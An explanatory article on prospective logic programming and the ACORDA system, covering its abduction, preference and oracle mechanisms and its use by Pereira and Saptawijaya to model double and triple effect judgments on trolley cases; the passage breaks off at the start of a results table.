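# Prospective logic programming and the ACORDA system as a basis for machine ethics

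## What is prospective logic programming, and what was it built from?

Prospective logic programming is a way of writing software agents that look ahead before they act. The agent considers actions it could take, or causes that might explain what it has observed, and works out what would follow from each. It then chooses among the results according to its preferences. Luís Moniz Pereira and Gonçalo Lopes developed the framework at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa in papers from 2006 to 2009, along with a working system called ACORDA, Portuguese for "wake up". From 2007, Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya used ACORDA to model judgments on trolley problems, thought experiments in which saving several people from a runaway trolley means harming someone else. Their work is part of machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they choose.

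Prospective logic programming grew out of logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and if-then rules and the computer derives conclusions from them. By the early 2000s, some logic programming languages let a program add to its own rules, or override them, while it runs. This creates a problem when a program can change itself in more than one way, because it then has several possible futures. Lopes and Pereira took up this problem in 2006 in *Prospective Logic Programming with ACORDA*. They wanted the program to look ahead to those futures from its present state, compare them and commit to one.

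In their dental example, a patient feels pain when the dentist taps a tooth, and three conditions could be the cause. Each examination gives the dentist new information, which changes the diagnoses worth considering and the examinations worth doing next.

### The basic concepts in one small program

In 2005 Dell'Acqua and Pereira, in *Preferential theory revision*, used the example of an agent called Claire, who will drink either tea or coffee but not both. Stripped down, Claire's situation takes four rules:

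```
drink  ← tea
drink  ← coffee
tea    ← not coffee
coffee ← not tea
```

The arrow means "if", so the statement on the left holds if everything on the right holds. A rule with nothing on the right is a fact. The word "not" stands for default negation, so "not coffee" holds as long as nothing in the program supports coffee. This requires no proof that there will be no coffee, and the conclusion no longer holds if the program later supports coffee.

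The last two rules form a loop, since each drink holds if the other does not. A stable model is a complete and self-supporting assignment of true and false to the program's statements. To test a candidate, one checks which "not" conditions it satisfies and derives whatever the rules yield with those conditions fixed. The candidate is a stable model if the derivation produces exactly the same assignment.

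Suppose the guess is that tea and drink are true and coffee is false. Then "not coffee" holds, which yields tea, and tea yields drink. Coffee can't be derived because "not tea" fails. The rules yield exactly what was guessed. The same reasoning works with coffee in place of tea. A guess that includes both tea and coffee fails because neither "not" condition holds, so neither drink can be derived. A guess that includes neither also fails, because both conditions hold and the rules yield both drinks. The program therefore has exactly two stable models, one for each choice.

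The same program has a single well-founded model, a cautious reading that leaves tea and coffee undefined because each depends on the absence of the other. Drink is also undefined, although it is true in both stable models, because the well-founded semantics does not use reasoning by cases. ACORDA uses stable models to lay out the alternatives and the well-founded model where the agent needs one answer, especially in determining which goals it currently has, so that assumptions alone cannot create goals.

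An integrity constraint is a rule with falsity, written ⊥, on the left. Adding "⊥ ← coffee, high_blood_pressure" to Claire's program rules out every model in which both are true. If the program also contains the fact that Claire has high blood pressure, only the tea model remains.

An abducible is a statement that the agent may assume even though no rule concludes it. In the Lisbon papers, the programmer declares tea and coffee to be abducibles instead of writing the tea-and-coffee loop by hand, and an automatic translation produces rules that let the agent assume one or the other. A scenario is a stable model together with the abducibles assumed in it. Claire has two scenarios, one in which tea is assumed and one in which coffee is.

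Some loops have no stable model. Under the rule "a ← not a", a becomes true if it is false, but loses its support if it is true. Lopes and Pereira listed this as one of the limits of their system, because an agent that learns or composes such a rule has no model to move to and stops evolving. They planned to adopt a revised stable model semantics that always provides a model.

### The parts that went into the framework

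The self-changing program came from EVOLP, a language that Alferes, Brogi, Pereira and others introduced in *Evolving Logic Programs* (2002). EVOLP extends ordinary logic programs with the construct "assert", which takes a whole rule as its argument. Whenever assert(R) is true in the current model, the rule R joins the program at the next step. Newer rules override older ones that conflict with them, and the rest stay in force.

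Alferes and colleagues illustrated this with a program that controls a lift. Under the rule "request(F) ← push(F)", a request for floor F exists only at the moment someone pushes the button. Under "assert(request(F)) ← push(F)", the request becomes part of the program and stays there until the lift arrives and another rule removes it. Because assert can contain rules that themselves contain assert, a program can also change how it updates itself. If the lift's buttons start to stick with age, an update can stop the program from recording requests from a stuck button.

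The lift example also shows where the several futures come from. Suppose a signal arrives that may or may not mean the lift has reached a new floor. Alferes and colleagues coded this with two rules, "floor ← not no_signal" and "no_signal ← not floor", which have the same form as Claire's loop. These rules give the program two possible histories. After five steps, the lift is heading for the third floor in both, but in one it is already there and in the other it is still at the fourth. EVOLP can report what holds in every history and what remains unknown, but Lopes and Pereira also wanted a way to choose between histories.

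Prospective logic programming takes its method for generating alternatives from abductive logic programming. Abduction means assuming a hypothesis because it would explain an observation or achieve a goal. Given a program P and a set Δ of its abducibles (the hypotheses it may assume), an abductive stable model with hypotheses Δ is a stable model of P ∪ Δ, the program with those assumptions added as facts. If the goal is true in that model, Δ explains it. The difficulty is that n abducibles give 2ⁿ candidate sets, so ten already give 1,024.

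Dell'Acqua and Pereira reduced the number of scenarios by putting the criteria for choosing among them into the program. Earlier proposals often scored each explanation as a whole, which took a lot of computation, and used a general criterion that did not depend on the subject matter. Their program has rules for when the agent should expect an abducible, when there is a reason against it, and when one abducible is preferable to another. For example, Claire prefers coffee when sleepy, which leaves a single scenario. If she also has high blood pressure, that rules out coffee, and she gets tea.

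ACORDA combines these pieces using two existing systems. XSB Prolog computes the well-founded model and picks out the part of the logic program relevant to the current goals. Smodels then computes the stable models of that part alone, so ACORDA does not have to consider every abducible in a large knowledge base.

### From the first system to the journal version

The 2006 workshop paper demonstrated ACORDA on the dental case. The program had three possible diagnoses and no preference that decided between them, so the system requested X-ray results. These showed radiolucency, a dark area on the film, but no fracture traces, which eliminated the two kinds of fracture and left a lesion at the root. Once ACORDA had committed to the lesion, it began a new round of questions about the cause.

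Each scenario in this version could contain only one abducible, so an agent could not naturally represent two actions taken together, or an action combined with an uncertain circumstance. Dell'Acqua and Pereira had made the same restriction for simplicity, though they remarked that sets of abducibles were possible. Lopes and Pereira had a workaround, in which a single abducible stands for a combination, but the programmer then has to foresee every combination that might matter.

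In September 2007, Pereira, Lopes and Dell'Acqua removed this restriction in *Pre and Post Preferences over Abductive Models*, presented at the M-PREF workshop on preferences. They used cardinality constraints, which set a lower and an upper bound on how many members of a set may hold. The expression "1 {fish, meat, veggie} 2" lets Claire order one or two main dishes, while "1 {tea, coffee} 1" still requires her to choose exactly one drink. The paper also gave the formal definitions for sets that the earlier workshop paper on ACORDA had lacked.

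Their other contribution was a fuller treatment of a posteriori preferences, which compare finished scenarios by their consequences. A priori preferences, such as Claire's liking for coffee when sleepy, apply while the system is still generating scenarios. For example, suppose Claire can go to the beach by car or by train. The car is comfortable (utility 10) unless there is a traffic jam (utility −8), and on a hot day a jam has probability 0.7. The expected utility of driving is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−8) = −2.6. The train wastes time (−4) but is better for the environment (3), for a total of −1, so the train is the better choice. These totals depend on what happens in each scenario, so the agent can compare them only after generating the scenarios.

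*Prospective Logic Agents*, which Pereira and Lopes presented at the Portuguese AI conference EPIA in December 2007, described the agent's reasoning cycle as an abstract procedure, again with sets of abducibles. They conceded that it was too early for a complete formal semantics of the combination. Their diagram of the agent includes a box labelled "Moral Theory", for precepts that the agent must obey regardless of the utilities. They said the moral theory was outside the paper's scope and pointed to the work with Saptawijaya.

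The 2009 journal version, *Prospective Logic Agents* by Pereira and Lopes, has the same title and much of the same text. It adds inspection, a way of checking whether something holds in a scenario without allowing new assumptions to make it hold. For example, Claire may consider scones once she has settled on tea, but a wish for scones should not lead the agent to assume tea. Inspection also lets the agent see the side effects of a choice without changing the choice. In the same year, Pereira, Dell'Acqua and Lopes published *On Preferring and Inspecting Abductive Models*, a successor to the M-PREF paper.

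### Is this different from planning?

In 2006, Lopes and Pereira distinguished prospection from planning, describing it as "a pre-selection prior to planning". Both look ahead, but a planner searches for actions that lead to a goal within a space fixed by its list of possible actions, while a prospective agent is still establishing what the space contains. The 2007 paper gave two reasons for this difference. First, abduction can extend the agent's theory during reasoning, depending on context, so there is no definite set of possible actions. Second, choosing often involves acting on the world, for instance by running a test, which can remove options or add new ones.

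Pereira and Lopes illustrated the point with a tornado warning. Boarding up the house becomes an option only when the agent considers a tornado, and deciding to do it creates a need to buy boards. The set of available options grows during the search, but the programmer wrote every option and the conditions for its use beforehand. Planning systems have long attached preconditions to actions in much the same way. The dental program likewise contains the causes of the lesion from the start but leaves them inactive at first.

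An EVOLP update could also add an option that nobody had listed, but the worked examples do not use EVOLP for that.

The argument from testing the world holds against planners that compute a fixed sequence of steps and then carry it out, but it is weaker against work that already allowed for sensing. Poole (1997), in *The Independent Choice Logic for modelling multiple agents under uncertainty*, required a planner to produce a policy that makes actions depend on the agent's sensor readings. Such a policy sets in advance what to do for each reading, while ACORDA obtains the reading and then reasons afresh. This is a real difference in how the agent organises its search, but prospection is still planning in the broad sense.

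### Poole and Kowalski

Pereira and Lopes knew of only two other researchers, David Poole of the University of British Columbia and Robert Kowalski of Imperial College London, who derived the consequences of abducibles in a similar way. They wrote that both men represent candidate actions as abducibles, but that neither derives the consequences of other abducibles, such as observations. They also wrote that neither considers consulting an oracle (any outside source the agent can question) to settle an unknown condition.

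Kowalski (2006), in *The Logical Way to Be Artificially Intelligent*, argued that an agent should think "pre-actively", reasoning forward from candidate actions before it decides. His example was Aesop's crow, which sings when the fox flatters it and so loses its cheese. A pre-active crow would reason that singing brings the fox near the cheese, and would keep quiet. Kowalski suggested decision theory, among other methods, for choosing between actions. In his umbrella example, with a 10 percent chance of rain, the expected utility is −1 for taking the umbrella and 1 for leaving it at home.

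As it stands, the remark about observations does not fit Kowalski's text, because his abducibles represent observations as well as actions. A narrower version of the criticism is fair. His passenger on the London underground sees smoke, applies the rule that there is a fire if there is smoke, and concludes that there is an emergency, without checking for flames. Pereira and Lopes reversed the rule, so that fire causes smoke and so does tear gas. Their agent has to assume one of the causes, derive that a fire would also produce flames, and check for flames before it accepts that there is a fire. Pereira and Lopes also reported, from private correspondence, that Kowalski had not explored preferences, and his paper only names priorities as one alternative to decision theory.

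Poole's logic fits their description less well. It represents what is open as "alternatives", sets of options where exactly one option holds. Agents control some alternatives and nature controls the others, with a probability for each option. The logic program derives the consequences of the agents' and nature's choices together. In his example of a penalty kick, the kicker and the goalkeeper each pick a side, and nature decides whether the ball goes in, with a 90 percent chance of a goal if both go the same way. A later paper, *Abducing through Negation as Failure* (Poole, 1998), describes the goal of abduction as explaining why an observed proposition is true. Poole's rules also cover what an agent can sense, but they have no counterpart to ACORDA's practice of consulting an oracle halfway through and starting the reasoning again.

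Pereira and Lopes were right that Poole restricts himself to acyclic programs, in which no statement depends on itself, even indirectly. Such a program has exactly one stable model. Poole mentions that his logic must exclude a two-rule loop of the same form as Claire's, because each complete set of choices has to lead to a single world. He also excludes integrity constraints, because a choice from one alternative must never restrict the choice from another. He then represents all uncertainty with probabilities and all preferences with utilities. The Lisbon framework can use utilities too, but it keeps loops and constraints, so it can rule out a scenario that violates a constraint, however high its expected utility.

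## How does an ACORDA agent look ahead and choose?

In each cycle, an ACORDA agent identifies its current goals, reasons backward to the assumptions that could achieve them, and builds scenarios from those assumptions. It then works out what follows in each scenario and compares the results. When a single scenario remains, the agent commits to it by adding its assumptions to the program as facts, and the next cycle starts from the updated program.

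### Identifying the goals

The programmer writes rules for when something becomes a goal. In the dental program, one rule makes it a goal to explain the pain whenever tapping the tooth hurts. At the start of a cycle, the agent collects every goal that is true in the well-founded model, so assumptions can't create goals. Lopes and Pereira mentioned that the agent could instead accept the goals that hold in every stable model, but this would take much more computation.

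An agent may have several goals that it cannot achieve together. Pereira and Lopes therefore turn each goal G into a query, try(G), that can succeed even in a scenario where G fails. This gives the agent scenarios that achieve only some of its goals, and it can later choose among them by importance or urgency.

An ACORDA agent must satisfy its integrity constraints. It adds "not ⊥" to every query, which discards any scenario that violates a constraint. A constraint can also prompt action when the agent has no active goal. In the tornado example, a constraint requires a response to any tornado the agent considers, and the available response is to board up the house.

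### Choosing what to assume

From its goals, the agent follows the rules backward until it reaches abducibles. It may assume one of them only if it has a reason to expect it and no reason against it:

```
consider(A) ← expect(A), not expect_not(A)
```

The programmer writes the rules for "expect" and "expect_not" separately for each subject. In the version of Claire's program that Pereira and colleagues gave in 2007, she always has a reason to expect tea and a reason to expect coffee. Two other rules depend on her condition:

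```
coffee ⊳ tea ← sleepy
expect_not(coffee) ← blood_pressure_high
```

The line with the symbol ⊳ is an a priori preference, which ranks coffee above tea when Claire is sleepy. ACORDA translates it into an integrity constraint:

```
⊥ ← sleepy, consider(tea), consider(coffee), tea, not coffee
```

If Claire is sleepy and both drinks are available to her, no scenario may contain tea without coffee. Since she can have only one drink, this constraint rules out tea. When two abducibles can occur together, such a preference allows the less preferred one only alongside the preferred one.

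Suppose the program has no information about Claire's condition. She has a reason to expect each drink and no reason against either, so there are two scenarios. If the programmer adds the fact "sleepy", the constraint that encodes her preference takes effect and only coffee remains. If the programmer then adds "blood_pressure_high", there is a reason against coffee and the agent no longer considers it. The constraint applies only while coffee is under consideration, so it no longer rules out tea, and Claire gets tea even though she is sleepy. Without the condition "consider(coffee)", the constraint would still rule out tea, her blood pressure would rule out coffee, and no scenario would remain.

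Preferences can also depend on other preferences. *Modelling Decision Making with Probabilistic Causation* (Pereira and Kencana Ramli, 2009) added that Claire prefers tea when she wants to socialise, and that she would rather socialise than stay awake when she is in the mood for company. So when Claire is sleepy and in the mood for company, she drinks tea.

Expectations can greatly reduce the number of combinations. In another example by Pereira and Kencana Ramli, the police are looking for the driver of a cab involved in an accident. The Green and Blue companies have three drivers each, which gives 63 possible non-empty sets of suspects. The program expects a driver to be a suspect only if the probability that the driver's company was involved is above 50 percent. Green's probability is 70 percent, so only its three drivers remain, which gives seven possible sets. However, the agent never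 considers the Blue drivers, even though there is a 30 percent chance that the cab was Blue.

### Working out the consequences

For each acceptable combination of assumptions, the agent reasons forward to work out what else would be true. In one example by Pereira and Lopes, an agent can spend the afternoon at the beach or at the movies. Going to the movies requires tickets, and a constraint rules out buying tickets without money. If the agent has no money, the movie scenario violates the constraint, and the agent chooses the beach without first trying to buy a ticket.

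The example of Claire's scones shows how a programmer writes an inspection. Under the rule "expect(scones) ← tea", an agent with scones as its goal would reason backward from scones to tea, and might assume tea just to make scones available. Pereira and Lopes wrote the rule with inspection instead:

```
expect(scones) ← inspect(tea)
```

Now tea has to be assumed for some other reason, such as Claire's thirst. In the implementation that Pereira and colleagues described in 2009, the system handles the inspection by adding the marker abduced(tea) instead of tea itself. It later rejects any scenario that contains the marker but not tea.

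Pereira and colleagues also used inspection to keep an agent from accepting far-fetched explanations. In their example, police have to contain a riot with tear gas or a water cannon, and there is smoke. Tear gas could explain the smoke, but it is much rarer than fire. The rule "smoke ← inspect(tear_gas)" therefore lets tear gas explain the smoke only if the agent also assumes that the police are using it to contain the riot.

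### Why some preferences have to wait

An a priori preference compares two abducibles, but the choice often depends on their consequences. Suppose assuming a leads to an unwanted result c, while assuming b does not. The programmer could write "b ⊳ a ← c". Pereira and colleagues pointed out that this works only for a very small program. Every other abducible that leads to c needs its own rule, and so does every combination of abducibles that lead to c only together. With several unwanted results, the rules can contradict each other and eliminate scenarios that the agent should keep. Some preferences, such as one for the scenario with the most assumptions, do not concern any particular abducible.

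An a posteriori preference avoids these problems by comparing finished scenarios. In the beach example, the agent first generates a scenario for the car and one for the train, and only then computes their expected utilities, which are −2.6 for the car and −1 for the train. The train is the better choice at the given 70 percent chance of a traffic jam, but the car would be better if the chance were below about 61 percent. The published program lists the probabilities and utilities but lacks the rules this calculation needs to connect the car with comfort and with being stuck in traffic.

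Pereira and Kencana Ramli wrote that ACORDA on its own "is not equipped to deal with probabilistic theory" and connected it to P-log, a logic programming language that computes probabilities. They also showed how a programmer can code the comparison between options with a predicate called select. In their example, tea has a utility of 0.8 and is available with probability 0.6, while coffee has a utility of 0.7 and is available with probability 0.4. Multiplying utility by probability gives 0.48 for tea and 0.28 for coffee, so the code selects tea.

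### Asking an oracle

In 2006, "a posteriori" choice mainly meant that the agent looked for new information when its a priori preferences left more than one scenario. Ranking scenarios by their consequences came in 2007.

Because questions to oracles can take up resources, the agent first reasons from what it already knows, with the oracles switched off. Pereira and Lopes gave the example of a robotic gripper on an assembly line. The controller orders it to close on a part, and the sensor reports that it has closed completely, which should not happen with a part in the way. The robot may have dropped the part, or the gripper or the sensor may be faulty. Testing the sensor takes up resources that other machines on the line need, so the agent does it only if reasoning alone cannot identify the cause. If the test confirms the reading, the agent concludes that the robot dropped the part.

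The 2006 dental session shows the whole process over two rounds. The program had three diagnoses, a root lesion and two kinds of fracture. Its preferences among them depended on facts the agent did not yet have, such as how loose the tooth was. All three scenarios therefore remained, and the agent switched the oracles on.

The agent drew its questions from the rules against each hypothesis. One rule counts against the lesion if the X-ray shows fracture traces but no radiolucency (a dark area), so the agent asked about fracture traces and then about radiolucency. The answers were that there were no traces but there was radiolucency. These triggered the rules against both fractures, and the agent committed to the lesion.

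This commitment activated a new goal, to find the source of the lesion. The agent considered an endodontic source, inside the tooth, and a periodontal source, in the tissue around it. It asked whether the gum had pockets and whether the tooth had been devitalised, and both answers were yes. Pockets count against an endodontic source only if the tooth has not been devitalised, so the agent could not exclude either source. However, the program also included a preference for a periodontal source whenever there were pockets, and this settled the diagnosis. New information can therefore decide a case by giving a reason against a hypothesis, as in the first round, or by activating a preference, as in the second.

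The session shows that the parts of the system work together on a small program. Lopes and Pereira ran one case with rules they had written for that case, so the session is not evidence of how well ACORDA diagnoses patients.

They also noted that an X-ray costs more than checking whether a tooth is loose, and that the system should take such differences into account. Pereira and colleagues did this in 2007 by treating the tests as abducibles. A first program derives the symptoms that each diagnosis predicts, and a second program chooses a test for one of those symptoms, preferring less invasive tests to X-rays. In their example, two simple tests tie for first place, and the agent arbitrarily picks the check for looseness. The tooth is firm, which rules out a horizontal fracture without an X-ray.

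### The five-step procedure

Pereira and Lopes defined the agent's cycle as a procedure with five steps:

1. Collect the goals that are active in the current state.
2. Compute the stable models of the part of the program relevant to these goals, with the integrity constraints in force.
3. If there is exactly one model, add its assumptions to the program as facts, switch the oracles off and stop.
4. Otherwise, if the oracles are on and there is no new information from them or from the scenarios, create a separate branch for each model. Add the model's assumptions to its branch and run the procedure on each branch from step 1.
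5. Otherwise, switch the oracles on and return to step 2.

If Claire is sleepy, there is one model and the agent stops at step 3. If the program has no information about her, there are two models, so the agent switches the oracles on and tries again. If it has no oracle to consult, it reaches step 4 and creates two branches, one where Claire drinks tea and one where she drinks coffee. Each branch simulates what would happen if the agent made that choice. The agent postpones the decision until later information eliminates one branch or something forces a choice.

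None of the five steps compares scenarios by their consequences. Taken literally, the procedure would give Claire one branch for the car and one for the train without using the utilities. Pereira and Lopes described such comparisons in the text and included them in their diagram of the agent, but did not say where in the procedure they belong. The order matters because an agent that ranks scenarios before step 5 can decide without consulting an oracle, whereas one that ranks them afterwards has to obtain the oracle's information first.

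The 2006 version of the cycle had an explicit step for a posteriori choice, but it consisted mainly of asking questions. In the 2009 implementation, Pereira and colleagues let programmers insert their own code for the final selection. *Inspecting and Preferring Abductive Models* (Pereira, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2011) reported a working set of selection mechanisms. ACORDA could therefore compare scenarios in practice, but how it did so depended on code outside the published procedure.

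The procedure also does not cover the case where no scenario survives. With no models, the test in step 3 fails, so the agent switches the oracles on and tries again. If there is still no model and nothing new to learn, step 4, which creates one branch per model, creates none, and the agent is left without a decision. Similarly, in the gripper example, no single diagnosis emerges if the test does not confirm the sensor's reading, and Pereira and Lopes wrote only that "other measures would have to be taken".

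### How XSB Prolog and Smodels divide the work

ACORDA carries out step 2 in two stages. First, XSB Prolog follows the rules backward from the goals and removes everything it can determine to be true or false. The rules that are still open form the residual program. Abducibles remain in it because ACORDA writes each one as a loop, like the one between tea and coffee, which XSB cannot resolve to true or false. Second, ACORDA adds the relevant preferences and passes the program to Smodels, which computes its stable models. In each model, every remaining abducible is either assumed or not.

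This division of labour matters because the stable model semantics applies to a program as a whole, so Smodels alone could not skip the irrelevant abducibles. To illustrate, Pereira and colleagues added chocolate mousse to Claire's options and made it preferable to coffee. When the goal is a drink, mousse never reaches Smodels because no rule for "drink" leads to it, so the preference for it has no effect.

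The number of combinations therefore depends on how many abducibles are relevant, not on how many the program contains. With 100 abducibles, of which five are relevant, there are at most 32 combinations instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The number still grows exponentially with the relevant abducibles, so expectations, constraints and preferences have to keep it down. Lopes and Pereira expected the system to cope with large sets of rules, but they reported no running times, and the published examples are all small.

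Leaving out irrelevant rules could also leave out side effects the agent needs to compare scenarios. Pereira and colleagues therefore had XSB also extract the rules for the consequences that matter to the comparison. The programmer has to specify those consequences in advance, so the agent may overlook a side effect the programmer did not think of.

### Limits that the developers acknowledged

The developers never gave a complete formal semantics for the whole cycle. Pereira and colleagues came closest in 2011, when they defined scenarios precisely and offered a proof that translating a program into a simpler form preserves them. This covers how scenarios are generated, but not oracles, branches or the updates between cycles. The translation as printed also contains an error, because it excludes the limits of each cardinality constraint as well as everything outside them. For Claire, who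 may have at most one drink, it rules out both no drink and one drink. The error looks like a slip in the inequality signs, and correcting them would fix it.

ACORDA also assumes that the world does not change while the agent reasons. It stores the answer to each question and reuses it, and external updates have to wait until the agent has finished. This is reasonable for information that changes slowly, such as an X-ray of a tooth, but not for a traffic report, which soon goes out of date. Lopes and Pereira suggested giving each answer a period of validity, after which the agent would have to ask again.

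Pereira and Lopes also deliberately left open how an agent should keep its branches up to date and when it should abandon one. They had not settled how branches with a common origin should share information either. The 2006 system avoided these questions by asking the user to choose when several scenarios remained. Pereira and Han noted that, even with branches, ACORDA selected scenarios only by their immediate side effects.

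Finally, if a single rule such as "a ← not a" reaches Smodels, the agent halts, even when every other rule is sound. Lopes and Pereira argued that an agent should have the chance to revise such a mistake, but without a model it cannot complete the cycle in which it would make the revision.

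## How was ACORDA used to model moral decisions?

Pereira and Lopes included a "Moral Theory" box in their agent diagram but left it for others to fill in. They wanted it mainly for agents with responsible tasks, and thought these agents should not always rely on probability and utility alone. Pereira and Saptawijaya supplied the first moral precepts in 2007.

In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2007), Pereira and Saptawijaya wanted a toolkit in which a programmer could encode any chosen moral rule. They were not trying to find the one correct moral theory for machines. They hoped the toolkit would help cognitive scientists study moral reasoning, help teach morality to children, and prepare autonomous agents for fields such as health care.

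The modelling began with the principle of double effect, which holds that harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a greater good, but not as an intended means to it. Marc Hauser and John Mikhail had separately tested people from many backgrounds on trolley problems and found that the participants' judgments fit this principle, even though the participants could not explain them.

### Six trolley cases

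Pereira and Saptawijaya took six versions of the trolley problem from Mikhail's research, along with the verdict he reported most people gave on each. In every version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts, and the action kills one man.

| Case | Available action | Verdict of most people |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Turn the trolley onto a side track where a man is standing | Permissible |
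| Footbridge | Shove a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley | Impermissible |
| Loop Track | Turn the trolley onto a side track that rejoins the main track, where a heavy man's body will slow it | Impermissible |
| Man-in-front | Turn the trolley onto a side track where a heavy object will slow it, with a man standing in front of the object | Permissible |
| Drop Man | Throw a switch that drops a heavy man from a footbridge into the trolley's path | Impermissible |
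| Collapse Bridge | Throw a switch that collapses a footbridge into the trolley's path, with a man standing on it | Permissible |

In the three impermissible cases, the man's body stops or slows the trolley, whereas in the other three, the five would survive even if he were not there. Counting deaths would not distinguish the two groups, because all six cases set five lives against one. Physical contact does not explain the verdicts either, because Drop Man and Collapse Bridge both involve throwing a switch.

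### The Bystander program

In the Bystander case, a man called Hank is standing next to the switch. The main part of the program is short:

```
side_track
on_side(john)
human(john)

expect(watching)
train_straight ← consider(watching)
end(die(5)) ← train_straight

expect(throwing_switch) ← side_track
turn_side ← consider(throwing_switch)
kill(1) ← on_side(X), human(X), turn_side
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) ← kill(N), turn_side
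```

Hank's two options, watching and throwing the switch, are the abducibles. In the running system, "consider" also requires the agent to assume the option in the current scenario, so the consequences of watching follow only in the scenario where Hank watches. In that scenario, five men die. If Hank throws the switch, the trolley turns, John dies and the five men live. The label "ni_kill" marks a killing as not intentional, and "i_kill" marks an intentional one.

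The program also declares the two options mutually exclusive, and it makes "observed_end" true whenever a scenario reaches either kind of ending. The moral rule then starts with two integrity constraints and a definition:

```
⊥ ← not observed_end
⊥ ← intentional_killing
intentional_killing ← end(save_men, i_kill(Y))
```

The constraint on "observed_end" removes any scenario without an outcome, such as one in which Hank neither watches nor throws the switch. The constraint on intentional killing encodes the part of the double effect principle that forbids using harm as a means. Neither of Hank's options involves intentional killing, so both remain.

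An a posteriori preference supplies the part about the greater good. The first paper wrote it as several lines of ordinary Prolog code. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA* (2007), introduced a shorter notation:

```
elim([end(die(N))]) ← exists([end(save_men, ni_kill(K))]), N > K
```

Here "elim" removes a scenario, and "exists" checks whether another scenario has a given ending. Watching causes five deaths and throwing the switch causes one, so the agent eliminates watching and throws the switch. A companion rule eliminates throwing the switch if it would cause at least as many deaths as watching, so the agent leaves the trolley alone in a tie. The program in the short paper allows any number of people on the side track, and a tie occurs when there are five.

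The agent applies the constraints before it counts deaths, so it rules out any scenario with an intentional killing without comparing death tolls. If the trolley threatened a hundred people and the only way to stop it were to drop a man in front of it, the agent would still not intervene. Pereira and Lopes had this kind of precept in mind.

### When a killing counts as intentional

In the Footbridge case, a man called Ian can shove whatever is standing near him onto the track. These rules determine how the program classifies the result:

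```
stop_train(X) ← heavy(X), on_track(X)
end(save_men, i_kill(N)) ← stop_train(X), human(X), kill(N)
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) ← stop_train(X), inanimate_object(X), kill(N)
```

In the model, a killing is intentional if a person's body stops the trolley. Shoving John therefore violates the constraint against intentional killing, and watching is the only option left.

The program applies the same two rules to Drop Man and Collapse Bridge. In Drop Man, the heavy object is John, so throwing the switch counts as an intentional killing. In Collapse Bridge, the heavy object is the bridge. John still dies, but the program records his death as unintentional, compares five deaths with one, and prefers throwing the switch. Man-in-front works the same way, with a rock as the heavy object.

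Pereira and Saptawijaya also changed some of the cases to test whether the moral rule still led to sensible decisions. In one version of Footbridge, Ian has John and a heavy rock beside him. The agent chooses to shove the rock because that saves the five and kills nobody.

In another version, either John or the rock is beside Ian, and the program does not specify which. The two possibilities form a loop, as tea and coffee do in Claire's example. Three scenarios satisfy the constraints: Ian watches with John beside him, Ian watches with the rock beside him, or Ian shoves the rock.

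The usual comparison of deaths would go wrong here. It would eliminate both scenarios in which Ian watches, because a scenario with no deaths exists. But that scenario needs a rock, so the agent would have no answer for the situation where only John is there. Pereira and Saptawijaya replaced the comparison with a rule made for this case:

```
elim([end(die(N)), stand_near(rock)])
```

This eliminates the option of watching, but only when Ian could have shoved the rock, so the agent is left with one answer for each situation. However, the programmer had to notice that the scenarios differed in their circumstances as well as in Ian's choice, and write a new preference to handle the difference.

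### The principle of triple effect

Philosophers tend to judge the Loop Track case differently from the people in Mikhail's research. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, reported that most moral philosophers who had expressed a view thought diverting the trolley was permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who devised the case, used it to argue against the principle of double effect. As in Footbridge, the five survive only because the trolley hits the man, but she doubted that an extra bit of track could make diverting the trolley wrong.

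Frances Kamm proposed the principle of triple effect to permit the diversion while still forbidding the shove from the footbridge. It distinguishes acting in order to bring about an evil, which remains impermissible, from acting because the evil will occur, which may be permissible. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) explains the distinction with Kamm's example of a party. The hosts want to have fun but would not give the party if they had to clean up alone. They expect their guests to feel indebted and help. They give the party because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

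Kamm's account of the Loop Track case has the same structure. Diverting the trolley stops it from hitting the five from the front, but creates a new problem because the track would bring it back towards them from the other direction. The collision with the man solves this problem. The person at the switch therefore acts because the trolley will hit the man, but does nothing extra to make it hit him. Kamm contrasted this with a case in which the trolley would jump over the man unless someone gave it an extra push. Someone who gave that push would be acting in order to hit him, and a person willing to divert the trolley need not be willing to do that.

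Liao found this unconvincing. A trolley from behind is as deadly as one from the front, so the aim is naturally described as keeping the trolley from hitting the five at all, and hitting the man is a means to that aim. Liao also argued that people can intend a death without doing anything extra to cause it. Suppose your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts, and you realise he is deathly allergic to them. If you pass the tray for that reason, you intend to kill him, even though politeness required you to pass it. Otsuka also thought that Kamm had failed to separate the looping cases from the footbridge, and noted that Kamm endorsed the principle only with qualifications.

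Pereira and Saptawijaya added the principle to their model in the 2009 journal version of *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*. They wanted to show that ACORDA could represent both principles and reproduce the different verdicts they lead to. They did not try to settle the philosophical dispute.

For this they wrote a third variant of Loop Track. Either a man is already standing on the side track or the track is empty. If it is empty, the person who throws the switch can also shove a man onto it. The important rules are these:

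```
end(save_men, standing_hitting) ← turn_side, man_stand_sidetrack

expect(shoving) ← consider(throwing_switch), empty_sidetrack
place_man_sidetrack ← consider(shoving)
end(save_men, placing_hitting) ← turn_side, place_man_sidetrack

intentional_killing ← end(save_men, placing_hitting)
```

In both endings the trolley hits a man and the five survive. Under the last rule, the killing is intentional only if someone placed the man on the track. The agent may therefore divert the trolley towards a man who is already there, but may not divert it and then push a man into its path.

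Pereira and Saptawijaya used inspection to explain the difference. When a man is already on the track, the agent assumes only that it throws the switch, and inspection confirms that there is an obstacle without any further assumption. When the track is empty, there is an obstacle only if the agent also assumes the shove, which inspection does not allow. This extra assumption corresponds to the extra act in Kamm's argument. The integrity constraint has already removed the scenario with the shove, so inspection does not decide the case.

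Moving from double to triple effect required a new definition of intentional killing and a more detailed description of the Loop Track case. The earlier Loop Track programs recorded only whether the object that slowed the trolley was human. The new program also had to record how the man came to be on the track. A programmer who adds a moral principle may therefore have to revise the cases to include the facts that principle depends on.

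### The results

The 2007 paper reported eight cases and variants, all under double effect. The 2009 version added a ninth, the triple effect variant. The middle column of the table shows the scenarios that satisfy the integrity constraints, and the right column shows those that remain after the a posteriori preference.

| Case | Before the preference | After the preference |
|---|---|---|
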